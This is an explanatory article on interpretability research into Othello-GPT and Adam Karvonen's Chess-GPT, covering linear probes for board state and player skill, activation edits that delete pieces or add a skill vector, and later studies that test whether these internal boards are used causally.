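# Adam Karvonen's Chess-GPT and its origins in Othello-GPT

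## Othello-GPT and the linear code for its board

Chess-GPT is a pair of small language models that Adam Karvonen trained in 2024 on written records of chess games. The models learned to predict each next character from the text of the moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. Karvonen could still read the positions of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill from the numbers that the models compute internally, and could change the models' moves by changing those numbers. Most of the ideas and tools for this work first appeared in research on Othello, a simpler board game. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, studied Othello-GPT, a network that predicts Othello moves.

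Both projects bear on a dispute about how language models, which learn only to predict the next item in a sequence, make their predictions. One view is that they rely on surface statistics, a long list of correlations between items that contains no model of whatever produced the sequence. The other is that learning to predict can lead a network to form a world model, which here means that the network represents the state of the game internally and uses that representation to predict moves. The difference matters because correlations that hold in the training data may fail on unfamiliar input. Board games are convenient for studying this question because a short program can work out the true state after any list of moves.

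Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) ran an early test with chess itself in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 200,000 games. They wrote each move as a pair of squares, so that "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. They then gave the network the beginning of an unseen game plus the starting square of the next move, and checked whether the destination it predicted was legal. If a bishop stands on f1 and the network predicts g1, it has lost track of the board, because bishops can't move sideways. Deep into games, the prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player moved, and 91.9% of the time for some other movable piece. The same architecture trained on only 15,000 games managed 74.0% and 65.5%. The higher scores are what one would expect from a network that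 tracks the board, but Toshniwal and colleagues did not look inside the network for a representation of the board or ask what form it took.

### The game and the network

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, two black and two white, and black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A single move can flip discs several squares away, and one disc can flip many times in a game. A transcript lists only the squares where players placed discs, so a network has to work out the flips to recover the board from the moves.

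Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT as little knowledge of the game as they could. It is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. They trained the main version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy, so the network could learn from them only which moves are legal.

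For each move in the transcript the network computes a vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream. It begins as a vector that stands for the move itself, and every layer reads it and adds to it in two steps:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier moves. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, then transforms that information. After the last layer, one matrix turns the vector into a score for each of the 60 squares. All the intermediate numbers in a run, including those in the residual stream, are called activations.

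The synthetic network's highest-scoring move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of past games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that opened with it (a quarter of all games), and retrained the network. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. These error rates cover only the network's top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network assigns to all illegal moves and found that it grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

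### Probes and edits

Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network using probes, which are classifiers that take activations as input and predict some property, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe multiplies the activations by one learned matrix W and turns the resulting scores into probabilities, softmax(Wx). A non-linear probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it can find more, but it can also compute things that the main network has not. As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on an untrained network. A probe that worked out the board by itself from traces of the moves should also do well there.

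| Network | Illegal top predictions | Lowest linear probe error | Lowest non-linear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |

For the synthetic network, the linear probe's error was at least 20% at every layer, not much better than on the untrained network. The non-linear probe's error fell as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

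A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, which meets only half of the definition of a world model. To test whether the network also uses it, Li and colleagues ran interventions, in which they changed activations during a run and checked whether the output changed as predicted. They took a game with board B and chose one disc to flip, which gives a board B′ with different legal moves. They then used gradient descent to adjust the residual stream in small steps, moving the probe's output toward B′. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because later layers otherwise restore part of the original board. Finally, they compared the N legal moves on B′ with the network's N highest-scoring moves, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included.

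Over 1,000 test positions, the model's predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board, B′. With the edit, they averaged 0.12. Each wrongly included move also leaves out a correct one and so counts as two errors, which means about six wrong moves per hundred edited boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is harder to attribute to surface statistics, because the training data cannot have contained a game that led to such a board.

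The championship network had the same architecture but gave a weaker result. Li and colleagues trained it on about 80% of roughly 140,000 games between human players. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Unlike the synthetic games, the championship games contain strategy, and there are also far fewer of them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) helps to separate these two effects. Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 from scratch on sets of different sizes and tested each version on the kind of games it was trained on. The version trained on the full championship set made illegal predictions 5.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the version trained on 200,000 synthetic games, a larger set. The shortage of data therefore probably explains much of the championship network's illegal prediction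 rate, although human games also follow familiar lines and are easier to predict. The comparison doesn't settle whether more human games would have given a clearer internal board. Karvonen took up that question in chess, where records of real games are plentiful.

### Mine and theirs

The gap between the two kinds of probe had two possible explanations. Either the network stored the board in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or it stored simpler features, which the non-linear probe then combined into black and white. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes about twenty hours of work in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda showed that the second was right. Nanda had noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One of them, in layer 5, responded on odd moves to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even moves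 to the same pattern with the colours exchanged. Because Black moves on odd turns, both patterns describe an opponent's disc on D1 and the mover's own disc on E2.

The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is called the mine/theirs encoding. This suits the task because Othello's rules are the same for both sides, so swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

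A small example shows why a linear probe for colour fails on this encoding. Suppose one number in the residual stream, v, is +1 when the disc on F5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Let a second number, t, be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Disc on F5 | To move | v | t | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | mine |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | theirs |
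| White | Black | −1 | +1 | theirs |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | mine |

Let v be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Unless a disc is flipped, its v changes sign whenever the turn changes. A linear probe for colour would need weights a and b and a threshold c such that av + bt is always above c for black discs and below c for white discs. For a black disc, the sum is a + b on Black's turn and −(a + b) on White's. These average zero, so c must be negative. For a white disc, the sum is b − a on Black's turn and a − b on White's, which also average zero, so c must be positive. No threshold can be both, so a linear probe can't get colour from v and t. A linear probe for mine and theirs only needs the sign of v. Colour is the product of v and t, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute, and Nanda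 suspected that the original non-linear probe did this.

The example also largely explains the middling score of the linear colour probes. In the average position, a little under half of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed at random between black and white for the others would be right about 73% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probe's best accuracy was 75.0% for black, white and empty. With the labels changed to mine, yours and empty, a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6%, slightly above the non-linear colour probe's 98.7%.

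In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how well one can predict the board from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. This crude method gets 80% of squares right in black and white, more than the 74% that Garg measured for the linear colour probe, so the probe's score is not evidence that the network computes flips. In the relative encoding, the crude method gets 81% and the linear probe 99%. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that linear probes for mine, yours and empty also work on networks trained on variants of Othello, so the success of these probes does not depend on the standard rules.

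Once the board is linear, an edit becomes a single addition. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent of the earlier experiment with

x′ = x + αp

where x is the residual stream, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the size of the push. They applied it at every layer. To flip an opponent's disc they pushed towards "mine", and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the 0.12 of the older method. They also erased discs, by pushing towards "empty", and there the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. These edits answer the usual objection to probes, which is that they detect correlations that the network may never use.

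The board explains only part of what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game neared its end. Edits to the board still worked in those late positions, where errors averaged 0.112 with an edit and 1.988 without one. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several ways to find legal moves, some of which need only part of the board.

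Nanda wanted to test the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Much of the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks assumes something like it. The residual stream is a sum of the contributions of all earlier components, so a researcher can split any linear feature into the parts that each component added and trace where it came from. That method would not have worked on a board stored in an essentially non-linear form. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had predicted a linear representation underneath, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original Othello paper, expected a non-linear one. Nanda was not trying to settle the dispute over world models. One heading in the post reads "This is not about world models", and Nanda considered it already clear that next-move prediction can produce one. Othello is also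 an unusually favourable case for finding a world model. The task requires only a board, so the network can devote about 128 of its 512 dimensions to it, where a general language model might use rules of thumb that take up less capacity.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a linear mine/theirs representation of the board even in a single-layer network, though editing that representation steered the predictions only in deeper networks. Yuan and Søgaard retrained seven language models on Othello, some with seven billion parameters, and found that their internal representations of the game largely align. However, even the models that almost never made an illegal single move failed roughly 3 to 6% of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row.

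## Reading the board and the players' skill from Chess-GPT

Othello-GPT had a much less accurate internal board when trained on human championship games than when trained on random ones. In his January 2024 blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen called this a major caveat to the Othello work. Random play can generate as many legal Othello games as needed, but stringing together random legal pieces of code doesn't produce useful programs. Karvonen (2024) therefore asked in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* whether language models form robust world models only when they train on large synthetic datasets.

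Karvonen guessed that the human Othello dataset was too small. Li and colleagues had drawn it from two online collections, one of 7,605 games and one of 132,921. Chess is far more popular, and billions of games are available online. Karvonen downloaded 16 million of them from the free chess site Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger Othello collection.

### Training and playing strength

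Chess-GPT reads games in PGN, the standard text notation for chess, in which a game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Its vocabulary is the 32 characters needed to write these games. PGN gives the type of piece that moves (N for a knight, no letter for a pawn) and the square where it lands, but usually not the square it came from. To track the board after "2.Nf3", a network has to infer that the knight came from g1, because White's other knight, on b1, can't reach f3.

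Karvonen trained two transformers from random weights, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both have a residual stream of 512 numbers, like Othello-GPT. The smaller took 72 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, and the larger took 38 hours on four. Each processed about 60 billion characters from a dataset of 6.5 billion, so it went through the games roughly nine times.

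The 8-layer network makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer network 99.8%. Karvonen also had them play against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, which rates about 1300 on Elo, the usual scale of chess strength. With a draw counted as half a win, the smaller network scored 46% and the larger one 64%. By the standard formula, a score of 64% means a lead of about 100 Elo points over the opponent. The networks can read at most 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns, so Karvonen stopped long games after turn 90 and gave the win to a side that was ahead by more than the value of one pawn in Stockfish's evaluation.

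Chess-GPT passed over its training data nine times, so it might have memorised games. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 of its games and found that, by the tenth turn, none of them matched a game in the training set. Chess-GPT was therefore not replaying whole games, but it could still have been reusing familiar fragments, such as common replies to a common arrangement of pawns. A high rate of legal moves doesn't rule that out either, so Karvonen looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations.

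### The board probe

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares to choose among 13 labels: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece on either side. Each probe is a matrix of 512 × 13 weights, and every layer has its own set of probes. He trained the probes on 10,000 games that were not in Chess-GPT's training data and tested them on another 10,000.

A chess move takes up several characters, so Karvonen had to choose where in the text to read the board. For White's turns, he read the activations at the full stop after the move number, as in "1.e4 e5 2.". For Black's turns, he read them at the space before Black's move. At both points, the previous move is complete and the network is about to predict the first character of the next one.

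The best probes got 99.1% of squares right in the 8-layer network and 99.6% in the 16-layer network. Probes on untrained networks got about 75%, which is less impressive than it sounds because at least half of the board is always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game. Karvonen also measured accuracy for each kind of piece with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. These scores are between 0.97 and 1.00 for the trained networks and between 0.47 and 0.69 for the untrained ones. In the 8-layer network, the scores are slightly higher for every kind of piece when it belongs to the player about to move. This may be because the network has to move one of those pieces next, so a mistake about them does more harm to its predictions.

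The January post gives lower accuracies for the two Lichess networks, 98.0% and 98.6%. The 99.2% in its main text comes from another network, which Karvonen trained on games played by Stockfish. For the paper, Karvonen reran some of the experiments with larger samples. The score for untrained networks also rose, from about 71% to 75%, which suggests that the difference comes from how the probes were trained or tested, not from a better Chess-GPT.

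Karvonen followed Nanda in labelling pieces as "mine" or "yours" and concluded that Chess-GPT uses the mine/theirs encoding too. The high accuracies alone don't establish this, because Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, and on White's turns "white" and "mine" are the same label. Such a probe would work equally well on a network that stored fixed colours. The evidence comes from a different probe in the January post, which labelled pieces by colour on both players' turns and got only 86% of squares right. This is roughly the accuracy to expect from a probe that detects pieces but not their colour. With 24 pieces on the board, a probe that recognised every empty square and every kind of piece, but assigned colours at random, would score 81%. It could do better by labelling pieces on White's side of the board as white.

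The encoding is also less convenient in chess than in Othello, where the rules are the same for both colours. In chess, white pawns move up the board and black pawns move down it, so swapping the colours preserves the rules only if one also mirrors the board, turning a white pawn on e2 into a black pawn on e7. Karvonen guessed that the network learns one "program" for choosing a move and reuses it for both players. To do this in chess, the network would have to mirror the squares as well as relabel the pieces, or adjust the program to the side to move. The probes can't show whether it does, because each one is tied to a fixed square.

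In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter network on Karvonen's Lichess games, with moves written as pairs of squares. They used a linear probe that labelled pieces as white or black and read the last layer after every move, by either side. It classified 97.0% of squares correctly, which should be impossible if the network stored colour only as mine and theirs. The notation, network size and layer all differ from Karvonen's set-up, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the mine/theirs encoding has weaker support in chess than in Othello.

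Unlike Othello, chess also raises the question of how a network represents the kind of piece. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. They found that the weights of a probe for kind and colour together are approximately the sum of the weights of separate probes for kind and for colour. This suggests that their network represents a white knight largely by adding a direction for "knight" to a direction for "white".

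### From squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99.6% per square can hide a good many faulty boards, and a single wrong square can be enough to make an illegal move look legal. If errors fell independently on the 64 squares, the share of boards with no error at all would be

0.996^64 ≈ 77%

for the 16-layer network, and 0.991^64 ≈ 56% for the 8-layer network.

However, errors are unlikely to be independent. In the 16-layer network, the average board has 64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26 wrong squares. In the worst case, every faulty board has exactly one wrong square, and about 74% of boards are entirely right. But a probe that misses a move will usually get two squares wrong, the one the piece left and the one it reached. If all errors came in such pairs, about 87% of boards would be right. If they were concentrated in a few confusing positions, the share would be higher. Karvonen gives no figure for whole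 boards, and the accuracy per square only shows that between 74% and 99.6% of them are right.

Empty squares also raise the average accuracy over the whole board. When Balogh and Jelasity counted only squares that held a piece, or where the probe predicted one, the accuracy for their Lichess network fell from 97.0% to 91.8%. Their probes got worse at locating pieces as a game went on, but overall accuracy stayed high because more of the board was empty.

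*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) introduced a benchmark that scores networks on predicting the complete state of the game. After each move, a network has to output 75 labels covering the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, the move counters and whether an en passant capture (a pawn capture available for only one turn) is possible. A prediction counts only if all 75 labels are right. Walker and Lyons trained four kinds of network, including a transformer, on 10 million Lichess games. With 17 to 21 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smaller Chess-GPT, all four correctly predicted between 99.85% and 99.94% of the states in unseen human games.

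These networks had the correct states as training targets, whereas Chess-GPT had only the text of the games. The benchmark therefore shows that networks of this size can track a chess position almost perfectly, but not that next-character prediction would lead them to do so. The networks' accuracy also depended on the test games. On random legal games cut to the length of human ones, the same networks got between 92.5% and 98.1% of states right. On random games of their natural length, which run longer, the best network of any size got only about 80%. All of Karvonen's board accuracies come from human games like those in the training set, so they may overstate how well Chess-GPT tracks unusual positions.

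### The skill probe

In human games, unlike random ones, the players' skill also affects which moves come next. A beginner is more likely than a master to leave a queen undefended, so a network that can tell them apart will make better predictions. Skill is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the data but is not recorded in it. Lichess publishes the players' Elo ratings with each game, but Chess-GPT receives only the moves. Karvonen expected the model to learn to estimate skill anyway and used the published ratings to train a probe for skill.

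The first version of the probe predicted White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, because the opening moves give little indication of skill. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen found this gap hard to interpret. Most games are between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a probe that always guesses the middle of that range will seldom be far off. It is also hard to tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player based on one game.

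Karvonen then gave the probe the easier task of classifying White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a second blog post by Karvonen, describes this probe as a 512 × 2 matrix, with one set of weights for low skill and one for high skill. The probe classified 90.5% of players correctly in the 16-layer network and 88.6% in the 8-layer network, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% in the untrained versions.

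Leaving out the middle range, which contains most of the dataset and all the players who are hardest to classify, makes these figures higher than they would be for ordinary games. Any two players from opposite groups are at least 500 points apart, a gap at which the stronger player can expect about 95% of the points in a match. The 90.5% therefore shows that the probe can separate clearly weak players from clearly strong ones. For a typical Lichess player, the average error of 150 points better indicates how accurate the probe is. The comparison with the untrained network is still fair because both probes had the same easy task, and it shows that training added a good deal of information about skill.

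Karvonen acknowledged in the January post that the network could be tracking a feature that correlates with skill, rather than skill itself. The number of recent blunders would be one candidate. Such a feature would improve the network's predictions in much the same way, and a probe's accuracy can't distinguish between the two. It also can't show whether the network uses the information, which Karvonen later tested by changing that information.

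In the 8-layer network, the board can be read most accurately at layer 5. The 16-layer network doesn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 11, which is also about two thirds of the way through. This is later than one might expect, since a deeper network could work out the board equally early and use the extra layers to choose a better move. The players' skill can be read most accurately at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network estimates skill in parallel with working out the board and a range of possible moves, and that the skill estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers.

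This order of events is plausible, but the probes are weak evidence for it. They show where a linear classifier can best read information, but the network may use it elsewhere. Skill accuracy also rises with depth in the untrained networks, which have learned nothing about chess, so some of the rise in the trained networks may have nothing to do with how they play. Karvonen called the rise in the untrained networks peculiar and had no explanation for it.

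### Human games and the weaker Othello result

Chess-GPT clearly answers Karvonen's question about synthetic data by showing that a network trained only on human games can represent almost the whole board linearly. This doesn't mean a small dataset would be enough, since Chess-GPT was trained on 16 million Lichess games, nearly as many as the 20 million in the synthetic Othello dataset.

The result also doesn't show why the championship version of Othello-GPT did worse, because Chess-GPT differed from it in game, notation and dataset size. A chess move usually affects two squares, while an Othello move can flip discs in several directions. PGN also identifies the kind of piece that moves to a square, while an Othello transcript gives only the square. Either difference might make the chess board easier to recover, regardless of how many games the model trained on.

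Balogh and Jelasity come closer to separating these causes, at least within chess. They trained the same architecture, with the same notation, on different-sized sets of random and human games. The table shows their results for networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The last column covers squares where there is a piece or the probe predicts one.

| Training games | Legal moves | All squares correct | Piece squares correct |
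|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| 500,000 human | 96.4% | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 97.0% | 91.8% |

At 500,000 games, the two networks make legal moves equally often, but the probe reads the board more accurately from the one trained on human games. Part of that advantage probably comes from the test, because Balogh and Jelasity tested each network on the kind of game it was trained on, and human positions are more predictable than random ones. Still, the table gives no sign that human games hinder the formation of an internal board, and it shows that more data brings large gains for both kinds of game. This supports Karvonen's guess that the Othello set was too small. A direct test would require training Othello-GPT on millions of strategic games. The human collections are too small for that, but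 games between Othello programs could be used instead.

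## Editing the board and the skill estimate, and what the edits prove

The probes show that Chess-GPT's activations encode the board state and an estimate of the players' skill, but they don't show that the network uses either to choose its moves. It could encode the position of every piece and still predict moves from something else, such as familiar sequences. To test this, Karvonen edited both representations in the activations and checked whether the moves changed.

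### Deleting a pawn

In Karvonen's worked example, Chess-GPT's highest-ranked move takes White's pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen removes this pawn from the network's activations and from a copy of the board that he uses to check legality. As Nanda did in Othello, he edits the activations with a single vector, here by subtracting a multiple of the c2 probe's weights for "my pawn" from the residual stream. The text of the game stays the same and still implies a pawn on c2. Karvonen then samples five moves from the edited network and checks whether they are legal on the board without the pawn. He always deletes the piece the network was about to move. As *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* explains, deleting a random piece would test little, because most of the moves the network favours would stay legal.

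The table shows the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Network | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is not conclusive on its own. Removing a piece seldom makes another piece's move illegal, so an edit that merely stopped the network from moving the c2 pawn would also score well. The figures for the original board are better evidence. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of the edited moves are legal without the piece and only 85.4% are legal with it, so at least 6.6% are legal only on the altered board. For example, a queen could move from d3 to c2, where the pawn would have blocked it. In the 8-layer network, the share is at least 8.6%.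 The unedited networks almost never make such moves, and suppressing the pawn's own moves would not produce them.

After the edit, the probe no longer detects a pawn on c2, but its readings for the other white pawns also become less distinct. Some interference is unavoidable because twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares need 768 directions, which can't all be at right angles in a 512-dimensional space. Subtracting one direction therefore shifts the readings for others.

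The size of the multiple Karvonen subtracts also matters. If it is too small, the network keeps moving the deleted piece, and if it is too large, the network outputs random characters. The results in the table use one fixed multiple for each network. When Karvonen tried a range of multiples for each position, at least one of them gave a legal move about 98% of the time. This is an upper limit, because he chose the multiple after seeing the moves, but it suggests that many of the failures with a fixed multiple come from subtracting the wrong amount and not from a faulty internal board.

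These percentages aren't directly comparable with the results of the Othello edits. The Othello scores also counted omitted legal moves as errors, whereas Karvonen checked only whether the sampled moves were legal. The Othello scoring method would not suit Chess-GPT, which learned from human games and gives very little probability to legal but bad moves.

Karvonen compared his edit only with no edit, so any edit of that size might have changed the network's top move. Davis and colleagues tested this on their 12-layer chess network, with almost 500,000 edits that likewise removed the piece the network was most likely to move. A random vector of the same length left the network's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. The probe edits also raised the total probability on moves legal on the altered board from about 41% to 88.8%. This strengthens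 Karvonen's claim that the network uses its internal board.

In one example, Davis and colleagues changed four squares at once. After 1.e4 d5, their network gave a 75.8% probability to moving White's e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. They then edited the activations as if Black had played 1...e5, which leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move. The probability of moving it fell to almost nothing, and the network favoured moving the d2 pawn instead.

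They also tried making the edits with sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. Neither of their two methods raised the share of legal moves much above the 41% that the network reached without an edit. Karvonen's post had described sparse autoencoders as a promising route to more precise methods, and this result is evidence against that for deleting single pieces. It doesn't affect his own edits, which used linear probes.

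### The skill vector

To change the level of play, Karvonen needed a direction in the activations that leads from weak play to strong play. He derived one from the skill probe, by subtracting its low-skill weights from its high-skill weights. He derived another without the probe, from the network's average activations between turns 25 and 35 in 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games:

v = mean(high-skill games) − mean(low-skill games)

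Adding a multiple of this skill vector to the residual stream should make the network play better, and subtracting one should make the network play worse. Karvonen applied the same change at every character of the game and kept it small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal. The vector from average activations worked better in every test, so the table gives its results. Each figure is the score over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level.

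| Network | Start of the game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | Standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen limited Stockfish's search differently in these games, which may be why the scores without edits are a little higher than the 64% and 46% in his other matches.

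From the standard starting position, adding the vector improves play only slightly. Karvonen attributes this to the network having little unused ability, since the average player in its training games is rated 1690, which is above the network's own strength. Subtracting the vector weakens play much more, but this is weak evidence that the vector represents skill. Arbitrary changes are much more likely to make a network play worse than better, and Karvonen doesn't report a comparison with a random vector of the same size.

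The most informative result is therefore the improvement after random openings. The 16-layer network's score rises from 16.7% to 43.2%, the 2.6-fold increase reported in the paper's abstract. That ratio is large partly because the starting score is so low. The random opening lowers the network's score by 52.9 percentage points, from 69.6%, and the vector restores 26.5 of them, or half. The 8-layer network recovers 15.6 of 33.9 points, or 46%. The result is similar in Elo, where the larger network regains about 230 of the 420 points it lost. These figures may all be slightly too favourable, because Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best.

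The skill vector is the same in every game, so it can't contain information about where the pieces are or which move is good. The extra strength must come from abilities the network already had. The result also shows that the direction separating strong from weak play affects the network's moves, which the skill probe could not show.

The skill edit doesn't show that the direction represents only skill. By turn 25, games between strong players may also differ from games between weak ones in their openings or in how many pieces are left, and the direction, as a difference of averages, would include those differences too.

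### Weak players or unfamiliar positions

Karvonen attributes the poor play after random openings to the network having learned to predict human games. If a game begins with 20 random moves, the players are probably not very good, so the best prediction is that they will continue with legal but weak moves. In support, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The rival explanation is that the network handles these positions less well because they are unlike anything in its training data. The vector restored half of the lost performance, and Karvonen acknowledged that he couldn't tell whether the other half has this second cause or whether a less crude edit would recover more.

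The 99.4% is compatible with both explanations. The probe may be detecting recent blunders, which are common among random moves, and the network could register those blunders and also play badly in the positions they lead to.

Karvonen's explanation holds only if a network can play weakly while its activations contain what it needs to play well. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found this in Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts a human's move from the position and the players' ratings. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ratings. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate whatever the rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings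 from 14.4% to 82.8%.

This makes Karvonen's explanation more plausible. However, Maia-2 receives the board and the ratings as input, while Chess-GPT has to infer both from the moves. After a strange opening, Chess-GPT may also play badly because it has inferred the board incorrectly.

Illegal moves help to separate the two explanations. The training games contain only legal moves, however weak the players, so predicting weak players would not explain a higher rate of illegal moves. Two studies of networks trained on human games found that the networks do make illegal moves more often in unfamiliar positions.

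In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested Li's two Othello networks by having each play whole games while replacing some of its moves with random legal ones. With no replacements, both networks finished every game without an illegal move. With 1% of its moves replaced, the championship network did so in 66% of games, and with 10% replaced, in only 5%. The synthetic network did so in 99% and 97%. The championship network's weakness therefore appeared only when games included moves it would not usually make.

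Vafa and colleagues also compared pairs of openings that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both openings, so a network with a consistent model of the game should accept the same continuations after each. They sampled up to 30 continuations after one opening, using only moves the network gave more than 1% probability, and checked whether every move also exceeded 1% after the other opening. A single exception counted as a failure. The synthetic network passed for 98% of boards and the championship network for practically none.

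This test is harsh on a network trained on human games, because strong and weak players may reach the same board by different routes, and a network that predicts players well should sometimes give different probabilities after each route. But this can't be why the network made illegal moves after replacements. Vafa and colleagues did not test Chess-GPT, whose internal board is much more accurate than the championship network's, so their result doesn't refute Karvonen's claim that human games can produce a world model. It does show that legal play in ordinary games is not enough to establish that a network has one.

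Balogh and Jelasity ran a similar test in chess. They trained 24 networks on six sets of games with four training methods and asked whether any was sound, meaning that its top prediction is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. To find failures, they had a program play White against each network and choose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective version tried every legal move and picked the one that led the network to assign the highest probability to an illegal reply.

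None of the 24 networks was sound. The most effective program was tested against two networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction, in games that began with openings from each network's training data. It forced an error in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, and in just under 40% against the one trained on Karvonen's Lichess games, although both make legal moves about 99.9% of the time in ordinary tests. From these openings, the network trained on human games was therefore harder to force into an error, the opposite of what Vafa and colleagues found in Othello.

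Much of this advantage disappeared when Balogh and Jelasity started the Lichess network's games with random moves. The error rate rose to 67% after ten random moves by each player and to 86% after thirty. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the error rate rose from 11% with familiar openings to 50% after thirty random moves by each player. Some of these errors are predictions that the game has ended when it hasn't under the rules. The network may have learned to make them from games in which human players resigned, so they don't necessarily mean that it has stopped tracking the board correctly.

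Both explanations are probably partly right, because unfamiliar positions can't explain the half of the loss that the skill vector recovered, and predicting weak players can't explain illegal moves. Karvonen's claim that the network has more ability than it uses after a random opening therefore stands, but the results don't show how much of the remaining loss a better edit could recover. Running the board probe on the same games would show whether the network still tracks the pieces after a random opening.

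### Evidence against a causal role for the board

Balogh and Jelasity also challenge Karvonen's interpretation more directly, concluding that in most of their networks, the board that a probe reads plays no causal role in predicting the next move.

One of their programs chose White's moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should also have led to illegal replies. The program did make the probe less accurate, but it forced illegal replies in only about 6% of games against the Lichess network, fewer than random moves did. When the network did play an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule the move out.

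Training the network and the probe together also made little difference. The Lichess network's probe became close to 100% accurate, but the most effective program still forced an error in about 35% of games. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the probe's reading, and the direction in which it would most affect the next prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular.

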